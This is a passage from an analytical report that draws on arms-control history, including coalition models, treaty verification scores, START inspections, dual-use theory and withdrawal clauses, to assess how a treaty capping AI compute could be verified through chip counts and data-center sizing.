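| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins the first two or stays out. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so the agreement ends up with three members and achieves only 12 percent of the possible gain. Even if all ten signed, any one of them could raise its benefit from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving.

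The number three is specific to this formula. With other assumptions about costs and benefits, Barrett gets stable agreements of any size from zero to all N countries, but large ones form only when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway. Repeating the game allows harsher punishments and larger agreements, but the pattern remains. In one set of examples, the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation rises from 67 to 102 as cutting pollution gets cheaper, while the gains from cooperating fall by more than half.

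FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* checks the theory against actual treaties. The North Pacific fur seal treaty of 1911 had only four parties and worked well. It banned hunting at sea and compensated Canada and Japan, the two that gave up the most, with a share of the pelts. If the parties could not agree on how to deal with a violation, any of them could end the treaty with nine months' notice.

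The Montreal Protocol is the hardest case for Barrett, because it imposed deep cuts and attracted many members. He answers that the United States would have gained by cutting alone. A 1988 US government study estimated that unilateral cuts would bring the country about $1.4 trillion in benefits and cost it $21 billion, so the protocol may have achieved little beyond what self-interest would have. This argument relies heavily on one estimate for one rich country. The simple model also leaves out trade restrictions, though South Korea joined after the protocol had put its export trade at risk.

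Later researchers have questioned whether agreements must stay small. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, assume that members cooperate only partly, and find that an agreement can start small and grow large. But broad agreements are shallow and don't last as long as narrow, deep ones. Splitting the world into groups may not help, since VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that Barrett's result still holds when many countries can form two agreements instead of one.

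A compute cap could start with fewer members than a climate treaty, because a few countries hold most of the advanced chips and the machines that make them. In the simplest case of Barrett's model, if there were only two countries, both would sign. But Barrett assumes that every country benefits from the others' restraint and that none can gain by getting ahead. His model is therefore a poor guide to governments that expect to win the AI race, though it suits those that mainly fear an AI nobody controls.

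## Comparisons across treaties: verification, dual use and exit

Formal models reduce verification to a single figure, such as the chance of detecting a breach in one period, but real treaties differ in who inspects, where inspectors may go and whether the host can refuse them. Teams working with a database at Uppsala University in Sweden have compared these details across more than a hundred agreements, and two American political scientists have compared the technologies that treaties limit. These comparisons can show which features occur together, but they cannot show that strong verification makes a limit last, because governments tend to sign only limits they expect to be able to check.

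### Scores for 31 agreements

The database belongs to Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament. In April 2026 the centre brought together about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students to work with it for two days. One team, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored verification in 31 agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines six variables:

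| Variable | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | how many ways of checking compliance the agreement provides | 2.0 |
| Access | how far inspectors may go | 2.0 |
| Triggers | whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or reject them | 1.5 |
| Phases | how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Independence | whether a third party inspects or the parties inspect each other | lower |
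| National technical means | whether the agreement provides for the states' own satellites and sensors | lower |

The team gave less weight to the last two because it considers them institutional architecture that does not directly verify anything, but it did not publish their exact weights. If the score is a simple weighted average and each of the two has a weight of 1, full marks for access are worth 22 points, compared with 17 if all the weights were equal. An online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

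| Agreement | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | limits American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.7 |
| New START (2010) | lowers those limits | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | bans American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear agreement (2015) | limits uranium enrichment | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | lets members fly observation planes over one another | 36.5 |
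| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | bans biological weapons | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | bans military activity in Antarctica | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score an average of 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones, but there are large exceptions. The treaty on biological weapons, which are among the most dangerous, scores about half as much as Open Skies. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow each had the incentive and the means to demand rigorous checks from the other. This explanation fits the top three agreements but not the fourth, under which inspectors checked only Iran's facilities.

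The Antarctic score shows how much the results depend on the coding. The treaty scores 17, even though Article VII opens every station in Antarctica to the other parties' observers at all times, which is broader access than the United States and Russia have ever granted each other at home. The scores also reflect only what a treaty's text allows, not what happened afterward. New START scores 56.8 even though inspections under it stopped in 2020, six years before it expired. Because a team produced the ranking in two days, it is best read as a rough sorting. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists the article introducing the database as still under review.

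### Agreements with no oversight

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the top level, an independent body has the right to check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements fall into the lowest level, which has no oversight.

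The team calls these agreements fragile, but its count weights minor and major agreements equally, and some limits without oversight have lasted. The 1817 entry is presumably the Rush-Bagot agreement, which limited the United States and Britain to a few small armed ships on the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain. It has no inspections and is still in force. Neither side has had much reason to break it since the two countries stopped preparing to fight each other.

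By the team's count, governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The count for the 2000s is debatable, because in 2006 five Central Asian states signed a treaty that bars nuclear weapons from their region and requires them to accept IAEA inspections. The team may have left it out because the treaty relied on an existing inspectorate. The decline is still real, since the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 and New START has expired.

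*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses the same database to examine who does the inspecting in 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time, and an international body supplies the inspectors about 5 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international body supplies them 47 percent of the time. The 5 percent figure can represent at most four mechanisms, so the roughly tenfold difference is imprecise.

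They also found that all ten clauses against interfering with another party's satellites, and all seven against concealment, come from two-party treaties. An agreement between only the United States and China could copy these clauses from American and Soviet treaties, while an agreement with many members would be the first of its kind to include them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new inspectorate that would continuously monitor power grids, chip sales and cloud services and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a state with a powerful protector.

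Hiring inspectors would be difficult. By one estimate, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### What START and New START involved

The two highest-scoring treaties, START I and New START, also limited capacity. START I limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each. New START lowered the limits to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads.

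Satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not how many warheads are on the missile, so START I used a counting rule that assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. A Soviet SS-18 counted as ten, however many it actually carried. To make the numbers credible, neither side could test a missile with more warheads than the rule assigned to it, and both agreed not to encrypt the radio data that missiles transmit in test flights. The H100-equivalent in compute proposals works similarly, assigning each type of chip a fixed performance whatever job the chip is doing.

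New START counted the warheads actually loaded on missiles but counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of its load. Sixty bombers that could each carry 16 weapons therefore counted as 60 warheads instead of 960. The negotiators accepted this partly because bombers are slow and poorly suited to a surprise attack. A counting rule can leave out a large amount of capacity that the parties consider less threatening. A compute cap might do the same with chips that only run finished models.

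Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers every six months, including the base where each was kept. They also notified each other of changes between lists. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the list.

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. On arrival, the inspectors received the declared number of warheads for each missile at the base. They chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so that the inspectors could count the objects on its nose. The hosts could cover these objects, which hid the warheads' design but still allowed a count. If a fifth of the missiles at the bases carried more warheads than declared, inspecting one at random would have a 20 percent chance of exposing the breach, and ten such inspections in a year would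 have an 89 percent chance.

START I let inspectors stay permanently outside certain missile factories and check every vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited missile. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), New START dropped this requirement, possibly because it was expensive and the two governments trusted each other more by then. Each treaty had a joint commission that handled disputes by consensus.

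*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that the verification systems of START, New START and the INF Treaty had no known major failures. They detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record, and the systems were rarely tested. The weaker arrangements that preceded the IAEA's current system did fail. Inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb.

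### How New START ended

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections during the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia formally halted them in August 2022. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty, and the next month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues note that both governments said they would stay within the numerical limits. Each then had to rely mainly on its own satellites and intelligence services to judge whether the other was complying.

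New START expired on February 5, 2026. Its ten-year term could be extended by up to five years, and the parties had already used that extension in 2021. Just after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a successor.

The talks do not seem to have taken place. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no dialogue was under way. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. On October 19 Trump said he was open to discussing nuclear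 disarmament with Putin and Xi if the three met at the November summit in China, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm về*. Whether they discussed it there is unconfirmed.

Deciding who must take part has become harder. Washington wants China included, and Peskov says Moscow cannot ignore the British and French arsenals. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ* reports that France announced this year that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. A limit between two parties is easier to verify, but it lasts only while both consider other countries too weak to matter. A compute cap between the United States and China would face the same problem once a third country had enough chips.

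VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from a disarmament research center in Vienna, warns that if progress stays stalled, fewer people will know how to negotiate verification when governments next want an agreement. Warship builders lost skilled workers in the same way during the battleship pause. Any compute treaty would probably draw on this shrinking group of negotiators.

### Two measures of dual use

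In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that nearly every military technology also has civilian uses, and argue that two properties matter for arms control. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it. The harder military use is to recognize, the more closely inspectors have to look.

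The other property is integration, or how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. It depends on the range of uses and on cost, since cheap technology spreads further. Integration determines how much damage a close inspection can do, because an inspector who enters a building full of widely used equipment may learn about many things that the treaty doesn't cover.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 technologies, some in more than one period. The table shows four of their cases, with AI data centers added for comparison.

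| Technology | Can outsiders recognize military or forbidden use? | Integration: military / civilian | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | yes | low / low | limits, checked by satellite and later also by inspectors |
| Warships | yes | high / high | limits without inspections |
| Nuclear technology, including centrifuges | no | low / low | intrusive inspections |
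| Biotechnology since 1953, including fermenters | no | low / high | a ban without verification |
| AI data centers | the building yes, its use no | high / high | no limit |

Long-range missiles sit in silos at military bases, while space rockets take off from well-known launch centers, and neither has much other use. Warships have heavy guns and armor that merchant ships lack, so foreign intelligence services could recognize a warship without entering a shipyard. The naval treaties had no inspections, which avoided exposing other naval and commercial vessels to inspectors in the shipyards.

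A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel looks the same from outside as one that makes material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which it is. Nuclear plants usually stand apart from other activities, so a visit reveals little about the host's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. But they also saw that inspections would show Moscow they were not building a bomb, which would make an attack on Germany less likely. Iran now argues that inspections make an attack more likely.

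A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The organisms are microscopic, and the surrounding plant may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program after joining the ban on such weapons, and outsiders learned of it from defectors.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964, American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed because Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both programs, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in silos and space rockets had become larger, so the Americans dropped their demand for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

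Satellite technology became harder to limit over time. In the 1960s a military satellite was easy to recognize and had few uses. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the American and Soviet armed forces both depended on satellites for many tasks. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not prove that the shuttle was harmless without revealing too much.

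### How far the two measures explain the record

Vaynman and Volpe report strong support for their theory in 23 of 29 cases. Five cases fell in what they call the "dead zone", where military use was hard to recognize and the technology was widely integrated. Of these, only biotechnology produced a treaty, and it had no means of verification.

Some of the evidence for the theory is weaker than it looks. Motor vehicles count as a success for the theory because no treaty limits them, but governments have had little reason to want one. Each case was also scored by people who already knew its outcome.

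Chemical and modern biological weapons are harder for the theory to explain. Vaynman and Volpe score both as difficult to recognize, rare in armed forces and common in industry, yet only the chemical weapons treaty has an international inspectorate, which has access to chemical plants. Chemical companies took part in the negotiations and pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. Widespread civilian use therefore doesn't rule out inspections if the industry helps to design them. This is the most encouraging comparison for compute in their data.

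Vaynman and Volpe did not score AI or computer chips, because they excluded technologies that serve only as components of weapons. In their conclusion they place military AI in the dead zone and predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it. They expect governments to do better by limiting behavior, which others can observe, than by limiting capabilities. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November on military AI limits behavior. Vaynman and Volpe concede that such limits let states respond only after the damage is done, which does not help people who fear that the first serious accident would leave no chance to respond.

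Their prediction concerns AI systems, whose purpose is hidden in software. A compute cap limits hardware, and how hard it is to verify depends on its form. Under a cap on training runs, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing, which puts compute close to the dead zone. Under a cap on the total stock of chips, every chip counts whether it serves a hospital or an air force, so inspectors don't have to distinguish between uses. Compute then resembles warships, and the main remaining problem is what else inspectors might see while they count. However, a cap on the stock also restricts harmless uses, which a cap on training runs would leave alone.

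An essay published by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology such as AI, where the real contest is over inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This objection is strong against a treaty to limit AI as such, but weaker against a compute cap, because chips are among the inputs the essay lists and can be counted.

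### One cluster with many uses

A single cluster of chips may train a commercial model and analyze satellite photographs for an intelligence agency on the same day. It may also run chatbots, scientific research and weapons design. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider compute harder to control than chemical weapons, because sarin has no civilian use while the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. But this compares a finished weapon with a production facility. A chemical plant is a fairer comparison, because it also makes both harmless and dangerous products. A plant, however, needs particular ingredients and leaves residues, while a cluster can switch tasks without leaving a trace that outsiders can see.

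*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article in the military affairs magazine War on the Rocks, considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Such an agreement is easier to accept than a cap because it gives warning without setting a ceiling. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organizes its training.

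Daley concludes that the monitoring system must separate evidence of compliance from secret information, a property he calls filterability. The inspected party should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they see by accident.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if a monitor asks often enough. Suppose a monitor may ask only whether a site's weekly compute total is above a given figure. If the monitor can choose the figure, each answer can halve the range of possible totals, and ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. If the treaty fixes the figure in advance, the monitor learns only whether each weekly total was above it. A year of those answers could still show when a company's big runs began and ended, and the monitor could combine them with power data, satellite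 pictures and job advertisements. Daley adds that a government has to consider what future AI systems might extract from stored records.

Jane Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that new sensors and software may make cheating easier to detect without making agreements easier to reach, because the same tools also improve espionage.

Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain of its compliance. Opponents of the treaty point to the uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. His example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviets offered three. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground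 tests. Neither side had derived its number from seismology, and Daley expects similar arguments over what size of hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect.

The cycle is plausible, but he argues for it from a few historical cases and does not measure it. There are also counterexamples. Reconnaissance satellites improved both spying and monitoring in the 1960s, and the first American and Soviet missile limits followed in 1972. The satellites mostly photographed things that were outdoors, so neither side had to admit inspectors.

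### Checks that protect secrets

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had the same first stage. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026), inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. The article adds that nobody has a comparable physical signal for what an AI model will do.

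Designers of privacy-preserving checks reply that chips can produce a suitable signal themselves. Baker relies on a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The fingerprint is a short number from which nobody can reconstruct the weights. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the run, and they would repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same fingerprints. If the developer had hidden part of the run or lied about its size, the fingerprints would not match the record.

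The fingerprints keep the weights secret, but repeating a stretch of training requires giving the real weights and data to a computer that both sides trust. The method also does not cover undeclared chips.

Baker argues that the remaining risks would be no worse than those states have already accepted. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and nearly every country has disclosed its nuclear power plants to inspectors. By his rough estimate, inspecting the data centers used for very large training runs would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. He also notes that every strong verification system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones.

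His conclusion depends on research that he says still has to be done. He also wrote that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority and would tolerate less intrusion than in the nuclear case. Unlike a missile base, a data center often has a publicly known location, and its valuable secret is the software inside.

The demonstrations so far are small. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced the information leaked by checks in six limited verification tasks. He considers the method useful, but the work doesn't show that a whole monitoring system would withstand a government trying to defeat it. Cryptography can limit what a particular message reveals, but it doesn't determine how much doubt the US or Chinese government should accept.

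He proposes that American and Chinese specialists test candidate verification systems together before any negotiation. Seismologists from many countries did this for about twenty years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and the treaty adopted ideas they had tried out. Joint testing for AI would have to move much faster. The system would also have to give a warning during a training run, because a model can't be recalled once its developer has finished and copied it.

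### How parties may leave

Finke compared the exit terms of eight agreements, counting the ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol as one. The table follows his survey except for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice rather than the six he gives.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | at least to the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan |
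| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | unlimited | 3 months | nobody |
| START I | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | unlimited | 12 months | nobody |
| Paris climate agreement | no end date, no exit in the first 3 years | 1 year | United States, twice |
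| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol | no end date, no exit in the first 4 years | 1 year | nobody |

None of these agreements has a clause ending it once its purpose has been achieved. Most of the arms treaties let a party leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the party decides for itself whether they have. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect, and claimed in 2003 that only that one day of the notice period remained. Many governments still don't recognize its withdrawal.

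The nuclear ban treaty has an unusual rule that keeps a party bound if it is at war when its withdrawal notice expires. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so the rule has never stopped one from leaving.

Unlimited duration did not protect the missile defense treaty, which one party left. New START had a fixed term, and the parties let it run out. A fixed-term treaty ends if nobody acts, whereas an unlimited one continues until a government takes the blame for leaving.

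Finke proposes a five-year cap on training compute. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions under which the parties could safely raise the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Finke admits that a fixed end date would give developers time to prepare for a burst of training on the day the cap lapsed.

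A party could leave earlier with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He bases the figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and begins building a data center. The fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about four months, so signatories that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it finished. Four months is shorter than the notice period in about 72 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study he cites.

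The reasoning covers an outsider that still has to build data centers, but a signatory would already have them. Under a cap on training runs, it would keep them for permitted work and could start a forbidden run the day its notice expired. With 10,000 H100s, it would pass Scher and colleagues' ceiling in about three days. The remaining parties would have four months to respond, and each would have to give its own notice. A party that waited a month to give notice would stay bound for a month longer than the first party, which could reach ten times the ceiling in that time. The Washington treaty avoided this gap because one party's notice ended the treaty for all parties.

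Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. An escalator clause like the one in the London naval treaty of 1930 might also address his concern about outsiders without letting any party withdraw.

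## Engineering studies: counting chips and finding data centers

Inspections and notice periods can do little for a compute cap unless the parties can count each other's chips and find the buildings that hold them. The R Street Institute doubts that anyone can measure AI this way and says AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". It argues that nobody can count a model's parameters in a way that matches what the model can do, and that a research program that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. Both arguments are about models and research, whereas a compute cap would limit hardware.

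Engineers and data analysts have studied the hardware directly. They can estimate how much of it a given search would find, but they cannot show how much is already hidden.

### Candidates for the ton

Standard displacement worked as a unit because the naval powers agreed on its definition and a foreign naval architect could roughly check it from a ship's dimensions. Compute has five possible units:

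| Unit | What it measures | Who can check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | physical devices | makers, from production records, and inspectors, by counting | one new chip can do the work of several old ones |
| H100-equivalents | the rated performance of hardware | anyone with a chip count and the makers' data sheets | rated speed depends on the number format and differs from speed in use |
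| FLOP/s | speed, either rated or achieved | anyone for the rated speed, only people with access to the machines for the achieved speed | a large run may achieve less than half the rated speed |
| Megawatts | the electric power a site can use | utilities, and outsiders who can see the cooling equipment | newer chips do more work per megawatt |
| FLOP per run | the size of one training job | the developer, and inspectors with records or monitored chips | better algorithms get more from each operation |

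The H100-equivalent is the closest measure of computing capacity to the tonnage used in naval treaties. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organization Epoch AI, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An older Epoch AI chart compared 16-bit speeds. The choice seldom matters, since most chips run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. But a chip with the H100's 16-bit speed and no 8-bit mode would count as one H100-equivalent under the old definition and only about half of one under the new. Once a treaty fixed the definition, designers would have a reason to build chips that perform best on measures it left out, much as navies turned to cruisers when treaties limited battleships.

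Uranium enrichment is a closer comparison than warships. A centrifuge's rating in separative work units per year corresponds to a chip's FLOP/s, and the separative work needed for one bomb corresponds to the FLOP in one training run. The 2015 Iran agreement limited enrichment capacity, and inspectors measured it accurately while they had access.

Megawatts are the easiest unit to check from outside, but drafters would have to specify which equipment they were counting and whether they meant capacity or average draw. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database of 99 sites in late November 2026, puts the power capacity of the sites' computing equipment at 15.7 gigawatts (GW) and their total capacity, including cooling, at 20.4 GW. At that ratio, a site with a total capacity of 100 megawatts (MW) has about 77 MW of computing equipment. The chips alone account for roughly 50 MW, and the site typically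 draws 60 to 80 MW on average because some equipment is idle or under maintenance.

The same power also supports very different amounts of compute. The figures below come from that database and two Epoch AI site pages, *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Site | Power of computing equipment (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
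| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Omaha, Nebraska (Google) | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

A cap in megawatts would allow Oracle about two and a half times as much compute as Huawei for the same power, which Chinese negotiators would be very unlikely to accept. The cap would also loosen over time. Epoch AI expects Omaha's power to grow by two-thirds by 2028 and its compute to grow by a factor of four and a half. It also finds that the record power for a single site has doubled every ten months and the record compute every seven months. If both trends continue, a megawatt at the largest site will support nearly three times as much compute after three years.

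### What analysts have counted

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates sales from chip companies' revenue, prices and public statements, as well as analysts' reports. Most of its 90 percent intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then divides the chips among buyers.

Koopmanschap and Barten use these data to judge how much hardware a treaty organization could account for. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips, or 78 percent, to named companies. Chinese owners as a group held 1.12 million, and the other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

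Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of total computing power at just over 5 percent, which matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. The distinction would matter to inspectors because the number of physical chips would not be 20.2 million.

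A 5 percent error in this rough inventory would be about a million H100-equivalents, or a hundred times the cluster in the examples used so far. Epoch AI's figures also exclude smuggled chips and chips from small makers, and they include hardware that was not yet running. Epoch estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. A treaty would have to cover the idle chips too, because their owners could install them later.

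Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies rent chips abroad that are not included in their 5 percent share. A cap on each country's stock would therefore need a rule for whether a chip counts toward the country where it is located, the country of its owner or the country of its user. Epoch AI's first data set on use, published in September 2026, covers only five large developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

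Analysts have had more trouble locating the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had identified the sites of only 15 percent of the chips. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in November 2025 counted 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites, out of about 15 million delivered worldwide. It is now well out of date, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts coverage at 45 percent on November 6, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent. Epoch was able to locate more sites partly by searching more, since it had begun with only the largest and most visible.

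Epoch's coverage of data centers is weakest in China, the country an American government would most want covered. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the database were Chinese. It attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. A treaty would require governments to declare their sites, so searchers would only have to find undeclared ones.

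### Why production is easier to watch than stocks

New chips pass through very few factories. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. A cap on production would therefore need inspectors at a few dozen plants at most, whereas existing chips could be in any of millions of buildings.

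Inspectors could also check one company's records against another's. An H100, for example, carries five stacks of memory. If memory makers delivered 5 million stacks to a packaging plant and the plant reported 900,000 finished H100s, the memory for 100,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Some of that memory would be scrap, which the inspectors could ask to see.

A register of new chips would soon cover most of the world's compute if production kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, chips made after the register opened would make up two-thirds of the stock after one year and eight-ninths after two. A strict production cap would slow this, because unregistered chips would remain a large share of the stock for longer. Drafters who want both a low production cap and a complete register would have to work harder to find old chips.

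China is the main exception to the concentrated supply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimates the advanced capacity of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories. SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

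But processors are of little use for AI without memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte by then. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios puts Huawei's compute output that year at about 1 percent of Nvidia's. As the Chinese supply grows from this low base, a production cap without inspectors in Chinese factories would become less reliable each year.

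Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is technically sufficient today, because governments could halt production in the worst case. They leave out law, commerce and sovereignty, which are likely to cause more trouble than counting the chips. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims, and the other companies they name are based in South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. The Chinese government would have to trust counts made mostly in countries friendly to Washington, and also admit foreigners to its own plants.

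### Sizing a data center from above

A large data center gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment stands outdoors. Epoch AI looks for that equipment, together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, to tell an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. It then estimates the size of the site:

power of computing equipment = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

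The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the cooling water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

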